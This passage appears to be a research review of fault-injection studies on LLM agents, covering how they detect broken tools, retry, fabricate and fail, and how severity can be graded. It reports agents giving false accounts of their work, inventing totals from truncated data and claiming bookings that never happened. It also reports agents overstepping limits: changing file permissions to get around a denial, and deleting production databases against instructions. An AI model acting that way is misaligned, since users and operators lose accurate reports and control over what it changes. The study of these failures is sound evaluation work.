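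A recording only covers calls the agent has already made. If the agent responds to the fault by calling another tool, AgentCheck has no saved reply and sends the call to the real tool. That tool's data may have changed since the recording, and any booking or deletion it makes will be real. AgentCheck's built-in scenarios avoid this by supplying fixed replies. AgentCheck also injects only one fault at a time, so it can't test what happens when two tools fail together.

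| Injector | Which call fails | What lies behind the tools | Fault types |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Injector | All calls after a random selection, for most faults | Real MCP servers | 6 |
| ReliabilityBench | Any call, with a set probability | Simulated services | 8 |
| RetryRealistic | The first call that matches the task's target | Real files and databases, local web server | 9 |
| AgentCheck | One call that the tester chooses | Recorded replies, then real tools | 8 accidental, 4 for attacks |

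A test that compares several recovery methods should also give every method the same faults, so that none wins through luck. Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, use 100 tasks with predictable local tools and give each method an identical fault schedule. In their main benchmark, they tested the code that coordinates an agent's steps, and they added a live language model only in a smaller follow-up.

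### How often a run meets a fault

Whether random injection works well depends on the number of calls in a task. If each call has an independent probability *p* of a fault, then a call avoids one with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* calls all avoid one with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one fault is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each tool call independently has a 2% chance of a fault, an agent that makes 100 calls has about an 87% chance of encountering at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

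| Calls in the run | Chance of at least one fault at 2% per call | Chance at 20% per call |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 5 | 10% | 67% |
| 10 | 18% | 89% |
| 50 | 64% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 87% | almost 100% |

Short tasks are therefore poor tests at realistic fault rates, because most runs finish without a fault. Half of the faulted MCP-Injector runs had two tool calls or fewer, and at a fault rate of 2% per call, only about one two-call run in 25 would have had a fault. Injecting a fault into 95% of five-call runs would require a rate of about 45%, which few real tools approach. Testers can avoid this problem by injecting the fault at a chosen call, but the results then measure how an agent copes with a fault, not how often it will encounter one.

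The formula also matters when comparing tasks. Without faults, one type of agent in Gupta's tests averaged 2.1 tool calls on scheduling tasks and 5.4 on travel tasks. At a 20% fault rate, about a third of two-call runs would have at least one fault, compared with two thirds of five-call runs. An agent could appear worse at handling faults in travel tasks just because it encounters more of them.

Real faults are often not independent, and then the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose a calendar service works perfectly except for a complete outage on one day in 50. Its average fault rate is 2%, but an agent that makes 100 calls in ten minutes has only about a 2% chance of meeting a fault, and if it runs on an outage day, all 100 calls will fail.

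## How agents respond to injected faults

Agents usually react when a tool returns an error message, but often carry on as normal when it returns a plausible wrong answer. Most experiments support this contrast, but their estimates of how much damage faults do vary widely, largely because they inject different faults.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured separately whether agents noticed a fault and whether they recovered from it. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated services include a file system, a travel agency and a stock-trading account. Six models attempted each task without a fault and with each of four faults. The three explicit faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth fault was silent. The injector produced a wrong value of the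 right type by changing a number by 20% to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field.

A second language model then judged, from the tool's reply and what the agent wrote next, whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This model was not given any information about whether there had been a fault. Kraishan excluded 226 of the 1,920 trials because the planned fault never occurred.

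| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with one of the three explicit faults and in 58.8% of trials with wrong values. The figure for wrong values overstates how often agents detected them, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded. Compared with that baseline, wrong values raised the reporting rate by 32 points and explicit errors raised it by about 64.

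The baseline for the last column is 63.3%, which is how often two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state. Only the missing-tool fault scored clearly below it. Wrong values look almost harmless by this measure because it compares the state of the simulated services. An agent that reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user does not change the account, so the trial can still count as a recovery.

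Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials where they noticed a problem and 55.7% of those where they did not, but this comparison mixes faults of different difficulty. Within each type of fault, agents recovered somewhat more often when they noticed the problem. After Kraishan also adjusted for differences between models, this association was weaker and could have been due to chance.

Mazumder and Lia used fixed pass or fail rules instead of a judge for their main results, and they found a similar contrast. They ran five agent configurations on 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve fault types. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77. A third of the scenarios are attacks, so the totals are a poor guide to how agents handle accidents. The breakdown is more useful:

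| Agent | Tool errors (of 40) | Bad data without an error (of 40) | Attacks (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, first setup | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second setup | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Four of the five configurations handled tool errors almost perfectly, but all five did worst on bad data, which covers stale, contradictory, irrelevant and empty results. In one scenario, a user asked for the current population of India, and the injector replaced the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Although the tool's reply included the year, both Gemini agents and Llama presented the 2011 figure as current, while DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini gave a 2024 figure.

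An agent could catch that fault by reading the year, but some wrong values leave no clue. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may contradict an injected error before the agent acts on it, only afterward, or never. A detection rate for silent faults therefore depends on how many clues the tester leaves, and rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

Agents accept wrong results even when they know the right answer, so missing clues can't explain every case. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents carried corrupted results into their final answers in 68.0% of runs with a search tool, 40.1% with another agent acting as a tool, and 35.5% with a tool that runs code. Some models answered 85% to 94% of the questions correctly without tools, yet adopted the corrupted result on 49% to 60% of the questions they could answer on their own. One search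 result gave "11" as the name of the German chancellor, and agents adopted similarly unrelated answers in more than 10% of runs.

*RITE* (2026) gives the clearest estimate of how much an error message helps an agent. It tested ten models on online shopping tasks, presenting the same failure once with a visible error and once without. The models scored between 0.72 and 0.83 when tools worked, between 0.51 and 0.56 when the failure came with a visible error, and between 0.28 and 0.40 when it did not.

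### Why truncated data leads to fabrication

Kaynar and colleagues measured how often agents that miss a fault give the user a wrong answer rather than failing harmlessly. They gave four agents 30 tasks with known answers and graded each of 2,100 faulted runs as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. Honest failures included runs with no answer.

| Agent | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
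|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

These results cover only faulted runs, so they include tasks that a weak model might have failed anyway. The most informative comparison is between the two strong agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4. Haiku found the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek, but it fabricated more than three times as often. When Haiku did not find the correct answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time, compared with about a sixth of the time for DeepSeek and about a third for the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

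The type of fault made a larger difference. The last column of the next table excludes correct runs and shows how many of the rest ended in fabrication.

| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure | Fabrication among runs that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 63% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 37% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 16% |
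| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 37% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% | 33% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 20% |
| Program exits with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 25% |
| File or record not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% | 27% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 14% |

Truncated data leads to fabrication because the agent can still compute an answer from it. In one task, an agent had to add up revenue from a table, but the injector returned only half of the rows. The agent reported a total of 32,000.00 "across all rows" when the correct total was 48,750. It had added the returned rows correctly, but nothing in the reply showed that the others were missing. A refusal gives the agent no numbers to add, so it has to look elsewhere, report that it failed or invent a figure outright.

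Kaynar and colleagues tested this explanation by varying what the tool returned while keeping the task, tool and moment of injection the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with a refusal. Honest failures stayed between 23% and 25% in all three conditions, while correct answers rose from 42.0% with partial data to 60.5% with a refusal. In this experiment, a refusal helped mainly by prompting agents to find the data another way.

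The 78.1% rate of honest failure under denied permission therefore looks like a special case. Denied access produced honest failures mostly because it prevented success. Every tool returned the same refusal, and agents found the remaining route to the answer in only 6.6% of runs. They still fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs, slightly more often than after a timeout.

The researchers also report that agents which retried a failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. They conclude that agents fabricate because they accept bad data when they first receive it, not because calls fail repeatedly. The comparison supports this conclusion less strongly than it appears to, because a truncated reply never visibly fails, so runs with truncated data mostly fall into the group with few retries and raise its fabrication rate.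 The runs with partial or malformed data are better evidence. In 554 of those 609 runs, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, which suggests that agents seldom treated the result as unreliable.

Kaynar and colleagues found that fault type explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication, 1.6 times as much as the choice of model, which explained about 4%. Knowing the fault and the model therefore still leaves a good deal of uncertainty about fabrication in a single run.

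### Why some agents seem to survive almost everything

The reported effects of injected faults range from near-total collapse to almost none. Iannillo and colleagues gave agents 25 tasks on real MCP servers and had a language model score the results out of 10. Injecting faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23. The drop came mainly from poor answers rather than stopped runs, since agents still finished most of their runs, and among runs that finished both with and without faults the score fell almost as far, from 8.26 to 3.53.

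Gupta's results with simulated booking and support services were very different. With faults on roughly one call in five, agents passed 79 of 80 runs (98.75%) with timeouts, 78 (97.5%) with partial responses, 77 (96.25%) with a mixture of faults, and 75 (93.75%) with rate limiting, where the service refuses calls because there have been too many. Gupta concludes that rate limiting does the most harm, but a few unlucky runs could have produced the whole difference.

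Differences in the faults explain much of the gap between the two studies. Most of Iannillo and colleagues' runs had a permanent fault on every tool, whereas many of Gupta's faults went away on a retry, and many of Gupta's runs were too short to encounter a fault. Partial responses were also much less harmful in Gupta's tests than in Kaynar and colleagues'. Gupta's tasks mostly end in an action, such as a confirmed booking, which an agent can often complete without the missing data. Many of Kaynar and colleagues' tasks require the agent to compute a number from the data.

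Whether an agent can manage without its tools also depends on the task. In Iannillo and colleagues' tests, the score fell by only 19% for unit conversion, which a model can do from memory, but by 97% for a task that needed live data on popular video games.

A low score there does not always mean bad behaviour. In one run, the agent told the user that it could not reach the map search and offered to try another approach. The judge gave it 0 on every measure, although this was close to the best response available because every tool was broken. A score of 3.23 therefore reflects how much useful work agents did under these faults, but gives little idea of how often they misled users.

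### Finding another route

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that tests how agents respond when a retry isn't enough. It has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. A quarter of the tasks have only one route, so the correct response to a permanent fault is to stop. In the other tasks, an equivalent tool or sequence of tools can replace the broken one. In these tasks, the benchmark injects the fault into whichever equivalent tool the agent tries first, so an alternative always remains.

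Each task runs without a fault and with four kinds: an explicit error or a wrong result, each either once or on every call. These are the shares of tasks completed by four of the nine models, using an ordinary prompt:

| Model | No fault | Error, once | Error, permanent | Wrong result, once | Wrong result, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
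| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% | 22.8% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.3% | 18.8% | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Permanent errors were harder than brief ones for every model in the table, even though the agent could see both, so agents had trouble finding another route or knowing when to stop. Wrong results were harder still, and whether the fault went away made little difference, presumably because an agent that hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to retry. MiniMax-M2.7 completed far fewer fault-free tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more of the tasks in which a tool returned a wrong result.

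A prompt that warned of tool failures improved the results, but the pattern remained. With that prompt, the nine models together recovered suitably in 81% of cases after a single error and 38% after a permanent one. The corresponding rates after wrong results were about 28% and 18%.

Agents did best on tasks with a direct substitute for the broken tool. They did worse on tasks with no substitute, where they had to stop, and on long tasks with several branches, which had more possible routes. An operator who adds a backup tool can therefore expect some benefit, but less in a complicated workflow.

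Agents sometimes work around a fault in a way the operator would not want. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction in runs where file access was denied, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%. Kaynar and colleagues count changing the permissions as successful recovery, but it would fail Mazumder and Lia's test, which requires the agent to report a denied permission and not work around it. Which of them is right depends on whether the permission was set by mistake or deliberately, and an agent can seldom tell that from the error message.

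### Repeated calls and giving up

Agents sometimes retry a tool repeatedly after a fault, which takes time and money, but they rarely repeat exactly the same call. In Kraishan's trials, agents called the same tool three or more times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the fault type. They made three or more identical calls in a row, with the same arguments, in only 0.8% to 1.8% of trials.

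The higher figures probably overstate the problem because they include successful calls, and some tasks, such as moving a group of files, need the same tool several times. Kraishan did not compute the figure for fault-free trials, so we can't tell how much of the repetition is ordinary. The extra work was modest on average. A timeout or wrong value added about half a step to a run, a missing tool about one and a half, and a renamed parameter almost two.

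Iannillo and colleagues found three or more consecutive calls to a failing tool in 38 of 450 runs with injected faults. The longest series had 12 retries. The most expensive run made 52 tool calls and used 107,849 tokens, the units of text by which model providers usually charge.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they kept going because they tended to suspect the arguments they had passed, so they changed a detail and called again. No model worked out that the fault was permanent in any of the traces the researchers examined. One agent whose every tool had refused access wrote, "Since previous attempts denied access, maybe still can try?" It ran out of turns without producing an answer. Suspecting the arguments is reasonable, since bad arguments cause many real errors, but an identical refusal from three different tools should count against that explanation.

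Giving up too early is at least as common in some settings. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) returned an error to the first tool call in 199 short tasks and checked the model's next move. In 53% of the 808 failures they classified for one small model, it made a wrong call, often to the same tool with slightly altered arguments. In the other 47%, it made no further call and typically told the user to try again later. Gupta also saw agents abandon tasks after a rate-limit error that would have cleared if they had waited.

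Zhou and colleagues gave full credit for a correct retry and none for stopping. This rule is fair for timeouts, but the errors they tested also include failed logins. Retrying a login with the same credentials is usually pointless, and telling the user may be the better response, so some of the agents that gave up were probably right to stop.

### The harness and the size of the model

The harness affects what a model does after a failed call. Iannillo and colleagues ran the same two models in three agent frameworks, each of which supplies its own harness, and classified what followed 1,302 faulty calls:

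| Harness | Called a different tool | Retried the same tool | Made no further call |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench planner | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% |

The MCP-Bench planner prompts the model in every round for a new list of tool calls and an explicit decision on whether to continue, so the natural next step after a failure is to try another tool. In the other two, the loop ends as soon as the model writes a message without a tool call, which makes stopping easy.

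It is less certain whether one harness copes better than another. Faults lowered the planner's score by 0.93 points out of 10 more than LangChain's, and the OpenAI harness's score by 0.84 points more. Only the planner's difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only just, without correction for multiple comparisons. The planner also makes more calls, so it met 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain. Iannillo and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) addresses part of the question more directly. It compares different ways of delivering the same failure text to an agent and reports that the delivery changes the agent's behaviour.

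The experiment used two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Under faults, the larger model did not keep a greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, though the results were too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit or harm from size. The two models also scored about the same without faults (8.13 and 8.37 on completed runs), so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a clearly more capable model would cope better.

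Across the 21 models Zhou and colleagues tested, an error on the first call reduced accuracy by about 30 points on average, and larger models in the same family did not reliably lose less. Qwen3 lost 29 points with 8 billion parameters, 25 with 14 billion and 38 with 32 billion. Training seems to have mattered more than size. Among models built from the same 3-billion-parameter base, the loss ranged from 23 to 58 points. The model that lost the most had been trained to imitate examples of correct tool calls, and such examples may contain few failures to learn from.

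ToolMaze shows a small benefit from size. Among the six open models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in parameters came with a rise of 18 percentage points in fault-free success but only 5 points in recovery. They report that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly, but six models from different developers can't support a ratio that precise, since they differ in much besides size. All three studies support the conclusion that an operator should not assume a larger model will handle broken tools better.

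### Does reasoning help?

Kraishan's results appear to conflict here with those of Kaynar and colleagues. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before they respond, with non-reasoning models from the same families. The reasoning models detected faults less often, by 9.3 points overall (6 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4 for DeepSeek and 17 for Qwen3). They changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, and recovered about equally often.

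Kaynar and colleagues removed the step-by-step reasoning that their four agents normally wrote before acting. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and it increased for every model and every type of fault. With partial data, it rose from 38% to 52%. The share of correct answers hardly changed, so honest failures must have fallen from 37% to 29%, as agents that would have admitted a problem gave a wrong answer instead.

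Kraishan compared models with and without an additional thinking phase, whereas Kaynar and colleagues compared the same model with and without any written reasoning. Kraishan's prompt told every agent to work step by step, so the models without that phase could also write out their reasoning. In the DeepSeek and Qwen3 pairs, the two models had also been trained differently.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. Kraishan's judge could count a fault as noticed only if the agent wrote something about it. A reasoning model that spotted a bad result while thinking, then switched tools without comment, would be counted as missing the fault. This would produce the pattern Kraishan found, with less noticing and more changes of plan, although the data can't confirm this explanation. Kaynar and colleagues compared the final answer with the truth, which doesn't depend on what the agent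 wrote about the fault.

The difference Kraishan reports is also less certain within each model family. It is clear for Qwen3, depends on the statistical model for Claude, and could be chance for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek reasoning model also wrote some of its tool calls as plain text, so they never ran. The comparison pools all four faults, three of them explicit, so it doesn't show that reasoning models are worse at spotting wrong values in particular.

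On balance, Kaynar and colleagues provide better evidence than Kraishan about reasoning itself, because they changed one thing in the same model and checked the result against known answers. Letting an agent reason before it acts probably reduces fabrication. In Kraishan's results, however, paying for the reasoning version of a model brought no better recovery, which is a useful warning to buyers. Gupta compared ReAct, in which an agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion, which adds written reflection on past failures, and the results show no sign of a benefit from the added reflection. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

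### How current the tested models are

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, two versions of Qwen3 |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7, three Qwen models |
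| Mazumder and Lia | Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini |
| Gupta | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o |
| Zhou and colleagues | 20 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, o4-mini |

None of these studies tested the strongest models of December 2026. Zhu and colleagues came closest, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Most of the other systems were small, cheap or already old when the researchers tested them. Kaynar and colleagues used a newer, stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, but only to grade the answers.

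The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how today's best agents would score. Newer models have probably improved most at handling explicit errors, since even Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all 40 of Mazumder and Lia's scenarios with tool errors. The weakness with silent faults is likely to last longer, because it appeared in models ranging from Llama 3.3 70B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and even a more capable agent cannot detect an error that leaves no trace in anything it reads. *RITE*, from October 2026, found that the leading closed models kept an average of 52% of their normal score under silent errors, compared with 39% for open models.

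## Scoring the severity of agent failures

An agent that invents a revenue total can do far more harm than one that reports it could not open the file, though both have failed. The CRASH scale separates operating system failures by their effect on the user, but nobody seems to have published a version for agents, so the mapping below is a proposal. It treats the user's request as the function call and the agent's final message as its return value.

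| Grade | What the agent does | What the user learns from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Does lasting damage to outside records | Anything from nothing to a full confession |
| Restart | Keeps calling tools without progress until something stops it | Nothing while it runs |
| Abort | Stops without an answer or an explanation | That something failed, but not what |
| Silent | Reports a wrong result, or an action that never happened, as right | That the task succeeded |
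| Hindering | Admits a failure but gives the wrong cause | That the task failed, with a misleading reason |

The table leaves out cases where an agent admits that it failed and correctly explains why. In Ballista, a function passes the test if it returns an error code for a bad argument, and an agent that reports a broken calendar has done the equivalent.

The closest published scheme is in *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025), a small forerunner of the MCP-Injector study. Three OpenAI models used faulty tools to attempt five simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill. Of 225 runs, 148 were correct, 42 gave a different answer from the fault-free run, 29 ran out of time and 6 ended in an error message. None crashed. The three kinds of failure roughly match Silent, Restart and Abort, but none matches Catastrophic, because a calculator and an encyclopedia search can't damage records. The six error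 messages varied in quality. GPT-4 produced one, which asked the user to try the question about the date again, and a smaller model produced the rest by passing on the raw text of a software exception.

### A case for each grade

Deleted databases are the clearest Catastrophic failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from Replit that deleted a live production database against its instructions. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 deleted a production database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. Neither case comes from a fault-injection test, but a tool result that mislabelled a production database as a test one could plausibly lead to the same mistake as in the second case.

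Endless loops correspond to Restart, although most harnesses eventually stop them. Iannillo and colleagues set a limit of 50 minutes, which stopped 18 of the 20 faulted runs that their larger model failed to finish. A loop can do more damage than a hung program, because the operator pays for every round and each round may change something. It is also harder to detect, because Ballista's watchdog checked for processes that had stopped responding, and a looping agent still appears active. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports about agent software, lists retry loops and hangs as separate symptoms.

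The same study counts a session as crashed if the user can't continue it, even when the program is still running. That is a sensible definition of Abort for agents. It excludes a run in which Mazumder and Lia asked DeepSeek to create a file and made the write fail with a permission error. The agent checked the folder, read the surrounding files and then told the user that it couldn't create the file because it lacked permission.

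Silent failures include false claims about actions as well as wrong figures. In an example from *SSCBench*, a user asks an airline agent to change a reservation, and the injector blocks the change but returns a success message. The agent tells the user that it has changed the flight. In one version of the run, the agent reads the unchanged reservation only after making this claim. In another, it reads the reservation first and still makes the claim.

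One of Iannillo and colleagues' runs illustrates Hindering. The agent was supposed to consult the I Ching, a Chinese divination text, through a tool with a permanent fault. In four rounds of planning it guessed that its parameters had the wrong format. It then apologized to the user and said it didn't "have the ability to run the I Ching-related tools". It had the tools, but they were broken, and a user who believed the message would have had no reason to report the fault. Koopman and colleagues gave a similar reason for including this grade: a wrong error code can lead a program to attempt the wrong recovery.

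A tester should record what the agent changed separately from what it told the user, because a single run can deserve two grades. An agent that deletes the wrong calendar and reports success has failed both catastrophically and silently. In Antipov's case, the damage was just as lasting, but the agent told the user that the database was gone and took the blame.

### Where the order breaks

The CRASH order suits an ordinary workstation, but for an agent, Silent should usually rank above Restart and Abort in severity. A user who sees a crash or a timeout knows that the work is unfinished. A silent failure may lead the user to send the wrong figure to a client or travel to the airport on the wrong day, and the harm can keep growing until someone notices.

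*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which analyzes eight weeks of incident reports from one agent system in daily use, supports this order. Thousands of tests had prevented none of the new kinds of incident, and the best detector was a person reading the output. The paper concludes that operators should fear a crash less than "the confident paragraph" about a crisis that doesn't exist.

Stopping and honestly reporting the problem is not always safe. If the connection fails while an agent is updating a support ticket, the update may or may not have happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) points out that retrying may apply the update twice, assuming success may hide a lost update, and stopping leaves it unclear whether the update happened. An honest report must say that the outcome is uncertain, because "the update failed" might be false.

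Stopping can also do harm when a task has a deadline. If a user asks an agent to cancel a hotel booking before midnight and then goes to bed, an honest message at eleven saying it has stopped won't help much. An agent that refused every task would never fabricate anything, so a low fabrication rate is only useful alongside a reasonable rate of correct answers.

### What the tool can change

The same fault can be trivial or serious depending on the agent's other tools. Suppose `list_events` wrongly returns an empty list to the calendar agent:

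| What the agent can do | What it does after the empty reply | How someone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Tells the user the afternoon is free | The user checks before agreeing to anything |
| Create events | Books a second meeting at the same hour | Delete the event |
| Send invitations | Invites the auditors to the clashing meeting | Send a correction, though they may have made plans |
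| Delete calendars | Deletes a calendar that looks unused | Restore a backup, if there is one |

The agent believed the same wrong reply in all four rows, so a test that scores only whether it noticed the fault would give each row the same result.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates severity by four criteria: how widely the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone could detect the problem before it did harm. Its ratings are only illustrative, but the criteria fit the reported accidents well. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the deletion took nine seconds, which leaves a human supervisor almost no time to step in. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly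 erased months of work, though a complete and tested backup might have reduced the loss to a few hours.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined incidents with coding agents and found that catastrophic failures were associated with permission to change the surrounding systems. Only 18 incidents (3.3%) involved an agent silently breaking a working feature, but the data came from user reports, which probably overstate disasters and understate silent damage.

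Fault-injection tests seldom measure lasting damage because testers don't want to cause it. Mazumder and Lia advise developers to use read-only or isolated servers and to keep destructive tools out of the tests. A tester who wants to measure lasting damage can give the agent a disposable copy of the records and compare the copy before and after the run. The comparison would catch a deletion even if the agent never mentioned it.

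### What the scoring schemes leave out

Researchers currently sort agent runs in several different ways:

| Scheme | Outcomes | What it does not distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Pass or fail | An honest failure from a false confirmation |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Correct, fabricated, honest failure | A clear explanation from no answer at all |
| Mazumder and Lia, secondary labels | Recovered, safe abort, propagated, crashed | A false statement from a harmful action |
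| Iannillo and colleagues | Unaffected, partial degradation, graceful degradation, catastrophic completion, tool bypass, non-completion | A correct but partial answer from a partly invented one |

Studies can define a pass differently, so readers need to know each definition before comparing pass rates. Gupta counts a run as a pass if the booking exists at the end, so an agent that honestly reports a broken booking service fails. Mazumder and Lia's main results also use pass or fail, but after a timeout their rule requires the agent to acknowledge the problem without inventing a result, so the same honest report would pass.

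Kaynar and colleagues separate the two outcomes that matter most to a user who relies on the answer. They chose broad categories partly because model judges often disagreed about finer ones. However, they grade only the final answer, so an agent that reached the right total but overwrote an important file in the process would count as correct.

Iannillo and colleagues' six categories are more detailed, but the category names can be misleading. "Catastrophic completion" does not depend on lasting damage and includes the polite refusal about the I Ching, which scored zero on every measure. The honest report of a broken map search also scored zero, but they classed that run as graceful degradation.

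The "unaffected" category has a different problem, because it includes an agent that lost access to its conference listings and answered from memory. That agent scored 9.4 out of 10 for task completion, but a user planning a trip would want to know that the dates did not come from the listings. Another 56% of all runs fell under partial degradation. One agent in that group combined some retrieved data about fruit with figures from memory that varied in accuracy. The category doesn't show how many of these agents told the user which parts they had looked up.

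### Putting a weight on fabrication

A weighted cost makes the difference between the two main kinds of failure explicit. Let *f* be the share of runs that end in fabrication, *h* the share that end in honest failure, and *w* the number of honest failures that would do as much harm as one fabrication. If a correct run costs nothing and an honest failure costs 1, the average cost per run is

C = h + w × f

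The numbers come from Kaynar and colleagues' runs with injected faults. The last row adds their Monitor, a second model that watches the agent and can send a doubtful answer back for correction.

| Agent | Fabrication | Honest failure | Cost per run, w = 1 | Cost per run, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 0.37 | 2.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 0.32 | 0.82 |
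| Claude Haiku 4.5 with Monitor | 12.1% | 30.7% | 0.43 | 1.52 |

If all failures count equally, Haiku and DeepSeek look similar, with failure rates of 37.1% and 32.4%. If a fabrication counts ten times as much as an honest failure, Haiku's average severity score per run is two and a half times DeepSeek's (2.08 against 0.82). The size of the gap depends on the weight, but DeepSeek scores better unless a fabrication counts less than about two thirds as much as an honest failure, and few users would choose so low a weight.

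Whether the Monitor helps Haiku depends on how much more a fabrication counts than an honest failure. The Monitor reduced Haiku's correct runs by 5.7 percentage points, so it looks harmful if scored by a simple pass rate. But it also reduced fabrication by 6.9 points, so it lowers the total severity score if one fabrication counts as more than about 1.8 honest failures. At a weight of ten, it lowers the score by more than a quarter.

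The weight given to fabrications can also determine which fault an engineer should fix first. Across all four agents, denied permission caused more failures than partial data (93.4% of runs against 60.5%), but far fewer of them were fabrications. Partial data becomes the more severe fault once a fabrication counts for more than about 2.4 honest failures. At a weight of ten, partial data has an average severity score of 4.05 per run, compared with 2.31 for denied permission.

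### Who should choose the weights

The weights in published severity scores are arbitrary. Rabanser and colleagues give violations of an agent's rules a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and they acknowledge that such choices are subjective. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. Few people would consider those agents equally safe if the severe violation were deleting a database and the mild one were a small breach of procedure.

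The organization that deploys an agent is better placed than a benchmark's designers to choose the weights, because it knows what the tools can change, whether the backups work and how soon someone would notice a mistake. But its interests differ from those of the people the agent serves. After an honest failure, an employee has to finish the job, whereas most of the harm from a fabrication may fall on the customer. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. A missing refund is a small sum to an airline but may matter a great deal to the passenger. A company that sets the weights alone will tend to give fabrication too little weight, so customers or a regulator should have some say.

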